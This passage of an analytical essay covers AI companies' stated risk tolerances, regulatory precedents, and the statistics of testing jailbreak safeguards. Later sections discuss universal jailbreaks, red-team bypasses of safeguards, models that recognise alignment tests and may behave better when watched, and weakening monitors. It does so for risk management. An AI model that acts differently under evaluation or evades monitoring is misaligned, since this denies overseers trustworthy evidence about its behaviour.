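SaferAI scores what companies write, and what they do may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual accompanying report even though its plan promised to share evaluation results. A company might also have a strict but unpublished numerical tolerance. That could make its models safer, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept to the limit.

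The scores also measure whether a commitment exists more than whether it is a good one. A company that announced it would accept a 10 percent chance per year of killing a million people would meet the criterion for stating severity and probability in numbers. It would lose marks for failing to justify the figure, but justification counts for only a tenth of the tolerance score. If a company ever gets a high tolerance score, readers will be able to see its limit and argue about it, but they will still have to decide whether it is low enough.

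Ratings could encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. The leaders might be able to learn from these companies, but ambitious promises may also be easier to publish when a company is under less pressure to carry them out.

The weights are judgments, and other raters have ranked the companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other raters also consider safety research and reports on individual models. These differences matter less for the count of stated risk tolerances, which doesn't use weights.

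Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and expect low scores from an industry this young, so a median of 18 percent does not imply failure to meet a standard that others have already met. Three of the four researchers also helped write the risk management framework from which they derived the criteria, so the benchmark is largely their own.

They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's plan, which is a more direct conflict of interest. G42 came third overall, scoring 90 percent for both its risk committee and its commitment to external audits, and a skeptical reader might discount that ranking. But G42 scored only 7 percent on risk tolerance, so there is no sign that the connection helped it there.

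The scores also apply to plans as they stood in 2025. SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so SaferAI's score of 50 percent for Anthropic's policy on halting development no longer applies to the plan in force.

Some people object to rewarding firm commitments because rigid promises can distort a company's assessment of risk. Stelling and colleagues leave open whether plans should mainly help companies learn or let outsiders hold them to account. The objection to firm commitments applies more to fixing particular tests and safeguards in advance than to stating a risk tolerance, because a company could revise its tests every month and still tell the public how large a chance of catastrophe it would accept.

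## Choosing how much risk to accept

A company setting a limit on the chance of catastrophe it would accept has to choose a harm, its severity, a time period and a probability. It also has to say whether the limit covers one model, the whole company or the industry, which can matter as much as the probability. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants made these choices decades ago and published their reasons, some of which are surprisingly rough.

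### What a limit has to specify

Severity is the part of a risk limit that safety plans most often specify, but it sets no limit without a probability. Suppose a company promises to prevent "unacceptable risk of an event that kills 1,000 people". The expected deaths, meaning the yearly average over a very long run, are the number of deaths multiplied by the yearly probability of the event. The promise could allow a 1 percent chance each year, which means 10 expected deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million chance, which means 0.001.

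A risk limit needs to state severity as well as probability. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that a company unable to quantify severity could attach a probability to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That damage could mean an hour without power in one town or a month without it across a country, so the description needs to include at least the number of people affected and the length of the outage.

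Some proposals combine severity and probability into one figure. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. This definition makes different harms easy to add up, but it treats a one-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-10-million chance of a million deaths as equal because both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Anyone who thinks the larger disaster is more than 1,000 times worse, perhaps because a society might not recover from it, will want a separate limit for it.

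A separate limit also helps because "1,000 deaths or more" has no upper bound. A company could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on such events even if the event would kill a million people, which would mean 100 expected deaths a year. For this reason, regulators who limit deaths usually set a maximum probability for each of several levels of severity, with lower maximums for larger disasters.

The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a chance of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside the period. A company could avoid this by counting any later attack that relied on help the model gave during the year.

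Whoever sets a risk limit also has to decide which harms count, based on where they occur and how directly the model causes them. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulators, who in 1983 counted people within 1 mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another. An AI model can contribute to harm anywhere, so its limit may have to cover the whole world. Koessler and colleagues also consider a rule that would count harm by people who misuse a model but not harm to workers whom AI displaces.

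### Dividing a limit among companies and models

Suppose a government decides to accept a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that frontier AI, taken as a whole, contributes to an event killing 1,000 people. There are ten developers, each with four models in use, and the government gives them equal shares:

| What the limit covers | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
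| One developer | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| One model | 1 in 400,000 | 0.0025 |

If the government allowed each of the 40 models a 1 in 10,000 chance instead of dividing that limit among them, the total could reach 1 in 250, or 4 expected deaths a year. The statement "our risk will stay below 1 in 10,000" is therefore incomplete unless the company says whose risk it means.

Adding the shares gives an upper bound on the total risk even when the risks are connected. If an attacker could use any of several models for the same attack, the sum counts that attack more than once and overstates the total. The method fails if each developer assesses its own model in isolation and an attacker succeeds by combining two, so each estimate has to include what the model adds when used alongside the others.

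Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as a budget that a developer may divide unevenly among capabilities. A company that wants a model to be especially good at coding might allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks. *CENTRY* proposes a budget that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. It also treats risk as changing with a model's data, computing resources and deployment, so a company that gives an old model new tools may use up more of its budget without training anything.

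American rocket launches show how a regulator can split or merge a risk limit without changing it much. Koessler and colleagues report that launch operators used to face separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The total rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but an operator could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from toxic release.

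### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Under American rules for large airliners, any system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people must be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

British regulators derived the figure from the standards they had written for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10 percent of those came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against that shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically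 in no more than 100 ways. They gave each an equal share of the total, which came to one in a billion per flight hour.

The famous number is therefore an allocation, like the 1 in 400,000 above. Campos and colleagues present it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, which makes aviation look 100 times stricter than the derivation does. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, their reading would allow one such accident a century, while the derivation would allow one a year from system failures and more from other causes.

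The FAA also warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate and that meeting them is not enough. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. A calculation doesn't suffice if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. An AI developer could copy the figures but would have no such record to justify them.

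### Nuclear power and the background level of risk

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power, starts from the risks people already face. Under its safety goals, the risks to society from nuclear plants should be "comparable to or less than" those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

It quantifies this for people who live near a plant. An average person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their combined risk of prompt death from all other accidents. If ordinary accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the limit would be one in 2 million a year.

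The reasoning is easy to follow, though the choice of a thousandth is a judgment about how much added risk is significant. An advantage of the limit is that it tightens as the rest of life becomes safer. AI developers could similarly set a limit at a small fraction of the existing chance of a mass-casualty attack, but there is much less historical data on such attacks than on road deaths and falls.

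### The British limits and the duty to go below them

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets out the most fully explained set of limits. HSE first published its reasoning in February 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield had recommended that the public receive an account of nuclear risks. The later HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these yearly figures:

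| Limit | What it applies to | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A worker's risk of death; anything higher is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups | HSE judged it just tolerable over much of a working life, with the activities hardest to control in mind |
| 1 in 10,000 | The risk of death that an activity imposes on a member of the public; anything higher is unacceptable | HSE judged that the limit should be ten times stricter than for workers |
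| 1 in 1 million | Anyone's risk of death; anything lower is broadly acceptable | It is tiny beside the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime |
| 1 in 5,000 | An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 people or more; anything more frequent is intolerable | Ministers had judged a similar level just tolerable at Canvey Island |

The last figure in the table comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the criteria are guidelines and that this one applies directly only to major industrial installations.

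A company whose risk falls between the upper and lower limits is still legally required to make it as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a coal mine. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE explains that a precaution is therefore compulsory even if its cost somewhat exceeds its benefit.

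In practice, this duty reduces risk more than the limits do. Construction workers' actual risk of death in 1999–2000 was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers, and HSE writes that the individual limits "rarely bite". An AI company that copied only the upper limit would leave out the part of the British system that makes most workplaces safer than the limit requires. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving its framework onto web pages, but it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

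However, the duty could require very little of an AI developer if it were based only on expected deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million when comparing costs and benefits. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a 1,000-death attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent 0.09 expected deaths a year, worth £90,000. Even if the company had to spend ten times that, it would be little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. HSE accepts higher values for risks that people particularly dread, and its upper limits don't depend on this calculation.

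### Why nobody can simply copy a number

Limits on individual risk hardly constrain rare catastrophes. In a country of 60 million people, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people gives each person a 1-in-600-million yearly risk of death, far below the one in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. Even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would keep each person's risk at that acceptable level, though it would mean more than 8,000 expected deaths a year. HSE doesn't treat individual risk as decisive in such cases, and it believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

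Limits on large accidents are the better model for AI, but they vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. For transporting dangerous substances, Britain accepts a chance of one in a million but not one in 10,000. For fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland does not accept even one in a billion.

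The industry-wide limit in the worked example, 1 in 10,000, thus equals the British boundary and is 100,000 times the Swiss one. HSE's Canvey Island figure allows 0.01 expected deaths a year if an accident kills exactly 50 people. Keeping expected deaths the same would give a limit of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 1,000. This matches one developer's share in the example, although HSE intended its figure for a single industrial site. A company that says it follows "standards in other industries" could defend almost any number unless it names the standard and explains why AI resembles that industry.

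### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues found three ways regulators choose an acceptable level of risk. Some study the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, most seem to copy other industries, and a few compare costs and benefits systematically. The researchers don't recommend a specific level for AI, but they suspect that choosing one will require the last method because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

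One recommended way to use a risk limit is for a company to set it first, then use its threat models to find the level of AI capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company would mainly rely on for daily decisions. Setting limits in the same units for different kinds of risk also lets a company check that it isn't tolerating far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

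Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded it might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. This caution is sensible, but a limit that leads only to a notification is a process promise.

Campos and colleagues propose a firmer commitment, in which a company promises not to exceed its risk tolerance and to pause development if it can't achieve the safeguards needed to stay below it. In their fictional example, staying below the tolerance requires a specified level of security once a model scores 60 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. Campos and colleagues think few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer's main option is to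 limit what its models can do.

The two proposals agree on more than their wording suggests, since Campos and colleagues also concede that it is still difficult to link a test score to a probability of harm. They differ over what a company should do in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict rule gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. A soft rule, however, lets the company proceed even when the estimate is high. A company could combine the two, as ALARP does, by setting two risk levels. It would not release a model above the upper level, and above the lower one it would have to notify its regulator and reduce the risk further. The upper level would need a wide enough margin to allow for errors in the estimates.

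*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not use probabilities. It recommends that developers at a minimum identify "substantial" increases in risk compared with standard tools such as internet searches, and it defines substantial as greater than detectable. This makes the limit depend on how thoroughly a company tests. A study with 20 volunteers might miss an effect that one with 2,000 would find, so the company with the weaker study would face a looser limit.

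By April 2026, researchers still hadn't settled how to set risk criteria or decide whether to accept a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both as unresolved. It also explains that under established standards, an organization sets its criteria while planning, before it analyzes the risk. An AI company can follow that order even if its first limit is crude, and doing so stops it from choosing a limit to suit its finished model.

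### Whether a company may decide for the public

Public authorities set risk limits in aviation, nuclear power and British industry. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that AI companies are often left to set their own. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice because setting a limit involves deciding how to value human lives and future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Campos and colleagues agree that, in principle, regulators should set the limits through a democratically legitimate process.

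A company has a conflict of interest because it earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear most of the risk. HSE's limits, which reflect a similar concern, are ten times stricter for people who have a risk imposed on them than for workers. Nearly everyone an AI-assisted attack might kill belongs to the first group.

The best argument for letting companies set their own risk limits is that they already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a company that blames its vague wording on the immaturity of risk assessment will still operate with some risk tolerance, so it could state the one it currently uses. Until a regulator acts, a company that doesn't publish a limit will realistically still apply one privately.

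Publishing a limit tells people what a company intends and gives them a chance to object, but it doesn't entitle the company to impose the risk. Consulting the public or regulators, which is one of SaferAI's criteria, would give them that chance before the company settles on a number. Canvey Island is comparable, because the operators' own view that their sites were safe enough would not have settled whether the risk was acceptable.

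A company also can't cap the industry's total risk by limiting only its own. If ten developers each choose a limit of 1 in 10,000, the total could reach 1 in 1,000 even if they all keep their promises. When an eleventh developer arrives, either the total rises or the other ten must accept smaller shares, which no company can impose on its competitors. Only a regulator or an agreement among all the developers can cap the total. Until then, a company could publish the total it thinks the industry should stay under and the share it claims for itself, so that readers can add up the shares.

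### Whether benefits should loosen the limit

People accept the dangers of electricity and air travel because they benefit from them, so a risk limit that ignored benefits would be hard to defend. But benefits are hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated the benefits of aviation from airlines' revenue, calculated how much benefit society seemed to require for each death, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a company may earn little from a scientific advance that helps millions of people.

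HSE regards a risk above its upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, because simply comparing costs and benefits sets no ceiling on risk. The concern is greater for AI, where a developer that expects its models to cure major diseases could use that expectation to justify almost any probability of catastrophe, and the people who would benefit are not necessarily those who would die.

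It is reasonable to consider benefits when setting a risk limit in advance, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared reactors with coal plants. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too risky if the capability brings substantial benefits. If those benefits have already loosened the limit, the company would be counting them twice, the second time when it has a finished model to sell.

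### Total risk or added risk

A limit can cover the total risk of an attack or only the marginal risk that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk when a danger already exists without AI, as with cyberattacks. They insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

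The amount of added risk depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and case studies to estimate the risk in a world without language models, then calculates how much the models add. Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no such baseline, so their added risk is the same as their total risk.

A company can instead compare its model with those already available, but this can lead to the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns of. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread, so the next one can look acceptable beside them. Suppose each of ten successive models adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. Each stays within one developer's share in the earlier example, but together they reach the total risk allowed for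 the whole industry, and an eleventh would still pass the same test.

Measuring each model's added risk separately can also miss harm that interchangeable models make possible together. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking, as courts do, whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the model. If ten companies offer equally dangerous models, an attacker who loses access to one can use another, so each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, even though together the ten made the attack possible. Koessler and colleagues also worry that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

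A fixed baseline without language models avoids both problems. Each developer has to count the full risk its model would add if it were the only one, and the sum of their estimates errs on the side of caution. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage. To address this, a plan could let a company exceed its limit when a rival already sells an equivalent model, provided the company still publishes its estimate against the fixed baseline and admits that it is exceeding the limit. Readers could then see how much risk the company was accepting on the grounds that a rival had already done so.

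## Turning accepted risk into tests, and what the tests can show

A company that promises to stop 99 percent of jailbreaks has to explain why 99 percent is enough. It can derive the figure from its risk tolerance using a risk model, which describes how a catastrophe would happen and puts a number on each step. Stelling and colleagues ask developers to do this for every pair of capability and safeguard thresholds. The numbers are easy to multiply but much harder to find evidence for, and a test of the safeguards supplies only one of them.

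### From a tolerance to a bypass rate

Suppose a company has decided to accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people or more. It expects 50 serious attempts a year to get the model's help with such an attack. It also believes that someone who gets that help has a 0.2 percent chance of carrying out the attack, since they would still need materials, equipment and skill. Its risk model is:

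> Yearly risk = attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of then causing the harm

Strictly, this gives the expected number of attacks per year, which for small risks is almost the same as the chance of at least one. Without safeguards, every attempt would get through, and the yearly risk would be about 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, or 10 percent. The company has to cut this risk by a factor of 100, so the safeguards can let through at most 1 percent of attempts.

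The company should define an "attempt" before testing. In this model, an attempt is everything one attacker tries, which could mean hundreds of prompts over several weeks. A laboratory that counts each prompt as an attempt is measuring something different. If 1 percent of prompts succeed and an attacker sends 100 unrelated ones, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one works, and the yearly risk is 63 times the tolerance. To hold that attacker to 1 percent overall, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one prompt in 10,000. If a company promises a "jailbreak success rate below 1 percent" without saying what it counts, the limit could be either strict or very loose.

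The limit also depends on the other two numbers. If the chance of causing the harm after a bypass is 2 percent, ten times what the company assumed, the bypass rate can be at most 0.1 percent. A jailbreak test would not reveal the mistake, so the company could meet its 1 percent limit and report the result honestly while running a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe.

### How many clean trials a limit requires

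If the true bypass rate is 1 percent, the probability of seeing no bypass in *n* independent trials is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 trials. A laboratory that runs 299 trials and sees no bypass can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 1 percent. Dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of trials needed for this confidence level.

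| Attempts per year | Chance of harm after a bypass | Highest acceptable bypass rate | Trials needed, with no bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 1% | 299 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 500 | 2% | 0.01% | 29,956 |

If each trial is a realistic attack that takes one team two weeks, 299 trials take more than 11 team-years and 2,995 take about 115. Automated attacks take far less work, but the company then has to argue that they are as good as the human attacks it is worried about.

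Smaller tests can rule out only higher bypass rates. Even if a company tries 100 jailbreaks and none works, the bypass rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which in the example would mean three times the accepted risk.

A plan should also say whether its limit applies to the observed rate or the true rate. The invented promise in the earlier section, to withhold a model if more than 1 percent of a laboratory's jailbreaks succeed, limits the observed rate. If the laboratory made only 50 attempts, the model would fail after a single success, which is a rate of 2 percent. Even so, safeguards that let through 3 percent of attacks would pass 22 percent of the time. A better version would specify the number of trials or the confidence the company needs.

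### False passes and false failures

A false pass happens when safeguards that are worse than the limit get through the test, and a false failure when safeguards that meet the limit do not. The test with 299 trials is good at preventing false passes and bad at preventing false failures:

| True bypass rate | Chance of no bypass in 299 trials |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% (the limit) | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
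| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.02% | 94% |

Safeguards that actually let through 0.5 percent of attempts are twice as good as the company needs, yet they fail the test about 78 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, they would have to let through only about one attempt in 6,000.

More trials can reduce false failures without making the test more lenient. If the laboratory runs 1,049 trials and allows up to five bypasses, safeguards exactly at the 1 percent limit still pass only 5 percent of the time, but those with a true rate of 0.5 percent pass 57 percent of the time instead of 22. This requires three and a half times as much testing. The company also has to choose the number of trials and allowed bypasses before it starts, because otherwise it could stop whenever the count looked favorable.

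Repeated tests also need a rule. Safeguards exactly at the limit have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so a company that reran the same test after every failure would have about an even chance of passing by the fourteenth attempt. A company that repairs its safeguards between tests has a good reason to try again, but it should still publish how many times it tried. The laboratory should also use new attacks each time, because the repaired safeguards may stop little beyond the attacks used in earlier tests.

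The 5 percent cutoff is a convention borrowed from science. There is a case for demanding 99 percent confidence instead, because a false pass exposes people outside the company to more risk than it said it would accept, while a false failure means lost revenue and time for the company. At 99 percent confidence, a 1 percent limit would require 459 clean trials. But the extra trials help only if the calculation describes the real world, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

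### Attackers learn, and attacks resemble each other

The arithmetic assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the attacks people will use. Suppose the laboratory builds its 299 prompts by rewording 30 basic ideas, and each idea either works in every wording or in none. It has then effectively run 30 trials, and if none succeeds, it can rule out only bypass rates above about 9.5 percent, not 1 percent. Even a laboratory with 299 separate ideas can test only the attacks it thinks of, because nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from.

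Real attackers also share what works. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around a model's safety rules, the bypass rate for anyone who has read it can go from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in a day. In the example, the company tolerates half a successful bypass a year, and attackers make about one attempt a week. A published jailbreak would use up the year's tolerance in less than four days. If it worked for a month, the chance of a catastrophe from that month would be about 0.8 percent, eight times the yearly limit.

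The best public evidence suggests that a skilled attacker can bypass current safeguards, and that safeguards differ in how long this takes. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute could bypass every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. A company could reasonably describe the same safeguards as always breakable or as much stronger than before.

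A limit on effort suits this evidence better than a limit on the share of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how it would work. A red team measures how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards, and a separate model estimates how many would-be attackers that much effort would deter. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release. An acceptance criterion of this kind might require that no team of three experts find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours, and that the company fix any such jailbreak within two days of learning of it. The four-day figure shows why the promise about repair time matters as much as the test.

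### Models that recognize a test

Some tests look at what the model does of its own accord, such as whether it sabotages its developer's work or tries to avoid monitoring. The model can undermine these tests by behaving better when it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases in one test the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

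That doesn't show that the model changed its behavior in 96 percent of cases, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. But a company that wants to rely on the result has to rule out the possibility that suspicion made the model behave better. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 percent of trials. Then only about 12 of 299 clean trials would be evidence about ordinary use, and 12 clean trials rule out only misbehavior rates above 22 percent.

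Running more trials helps very little because the problem is bias rather than chance. The laboratory would need about 7,500 trials to get 299 informative ones at that rate, and the few scenarios that the model took for real might differ from the ones that matter. Making tests harder to recognize is the better remedy. OpenAI has also found that its newer models often notice tests, and inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

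A company can also monitor the model in real use, where there is no test for it to notice. Usually, one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. A monitor that passed its test with one model may therefore do worse with the next, so a plan that relies on a monitor should require testing it again with each new model.

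### Harms too rare to observe

Experience of running a system cannot replace a risk model when the acceptable risk is very small. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what evidence could justify a claim that a program on an aircraft will fail less than once in a billion hours. An observer who starts with no strong opinion and watches the program run without failure for some period should give it roughly an even chance of lasting as long again. To give it even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer would therefore first have to see a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

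Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as a careful development process, a good record for similar products, mathematical proof, and several versions of a program written by separate teams. Each can justify some extra confidence, but they concluded that even all of them together could not support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. In their view, a program might be that reliable, but its makers would have no way to show it before putting it into service.

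Aviation regulators deal with this by treating software differently from hardware. They require a disciplined development process, with more checks for software whose failure would be more dangerous, and don't ask manufacturers to measure the software's failure rate. AI developers likewise have some excuse for making process promises where no test could establish the result.

The tolerance in the example is far less demanding than one in a billion per hour, but it is still too low to verify by direct observation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model causes fewer than one catastrophe per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe, and developers replace their models within months. A clean record so far is therefore weak evidence that the tolerance is met, even across an industry with dozens of models in use.

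Breaking the risk into steps solves part of the problem, since bypasses are common enough to count in a laboratory. A company can also look for attempts in its usage records, although some may go undetected. But there are hardly any cases from which to estimate the chance that someone who gets help goes on to kill 1,000 people.

### Where the other numbers come from

Researchers who model AI misuse fill these gaps with expert estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each step of an attack. Their estimates link the score to a probability, and a benchmark limit such as xAI's has no such link.

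Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They split each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Some estimates came from human experts, who revised their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. Others came from language models simulating experts. A simulation then drew values at random from the estimated ranges many times to produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single figure. Language models can fill in hundreds of numbers with little effort, but estimates from the same model are likely to share the same errors, so they should not be counted as independent opinions.

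For biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. Safeguards on commercial models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA brought that estimate back down to 0.4 percent. A risk model needs estimates like these, but they may be unreliable. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, and testing showed that a model had already done so by the spring of 2025. Since they were wrong about a capability they could have measured, they may also be wrong about the chance of an epidemic that nobody has seen.

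How a company combines estimates can matter more than which experts it asks. Suppose three experts put the chance that a bypass leads to the harm at 0.02, 0.2 and 2 percent, and the company finds them equally credible. The median, 0.2 percent, gives the 1 percent bypass limit in the example. The average is 0.74 percent, mostly because of the highest estimate, and gives a limit of 0.27 percent, which requires a test of about 1,100 clean trials. A company that cares about expected harm should use the average, because using the median in effect ignores how much higher the risk would be if the most worried expert were right.

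### Whether the numbers are false precision

The result looks far more exact than it is. In the example, suppose the number of attempts could be anything from 5 to 500 and the chance of causing the harm anything from 0.02 to 2 percent. With a bypass rate of 1 percent, the yearly risk is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. A company that reports only "1 in 1,000" hides that range, and its board may treat the figure as a measurement.

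A company can also pick its inputs to get the answer it wants. If it lowers its estimate of the chance of causing the harm from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the acceptable bypass rate doubles to 2 percent, and the required number of clean trials falls from 299 to 149. No outsider could prove that 0.1 percent was wrong. Someone who distrusts companies might reasonably prefer an admission that they don't know to a calculation like that.

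The usual reply is that every decision implies a number, and Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily examine a tolerance that is only implicit in a developer's choice of safeguards. In the example, a company that releases a model with a 1 percent bypass rate and says the risk is below 1 in 1,000 must believe that the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that a successful bypass leads to the harm is no more than 0.1. That could mean 50 attempts and a 0.2 percent chance, or 5 attempts and a 2 percent chance. If the company stated these figures, a police force that sees 200 attempts a year could dispute them, whereas a statement that the safeguards are adequate would give it no figure to check.

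This reply is convincing about the limit but less so about the estimate. A company chooses its limit, so "1 in 1,000" can be exact even if the company can't measure the risk precisely. Its estimate of the risk is a judgment about the world, and giving it to two decimal places would overstate its precision. We also can't infer a single number from a decision. A company that has never thought about the number of attempts has acted as though the risk were acceptable, but it hasn't estimated anything, and writing down a figure afterward doesn't improve the decision.

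A company can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm by fixing its inputs before testing the model, letting outsiders supply the ones it can't measure, and publishing the range along with the reasons for it. It can also base the decision on the pessimistic end, which gives it a reason to pay for research that would narrow the range. In the example, the pessimistic end is 1 in 10, a hundred times the tolerance, so the company would have to hold the model back or learn more. Some developers would find that intolerable, but the range is a fair description of what they know.

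### Perplexity, a limit that is easy to measure

A developer might prefer to limit something it can measure exactly. OpenAI's chief scientist made a proposal of this kind in November 2026, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers compute it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to each token in a passage it hasn't seen, based on the tokens before it. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower value means better prediction.

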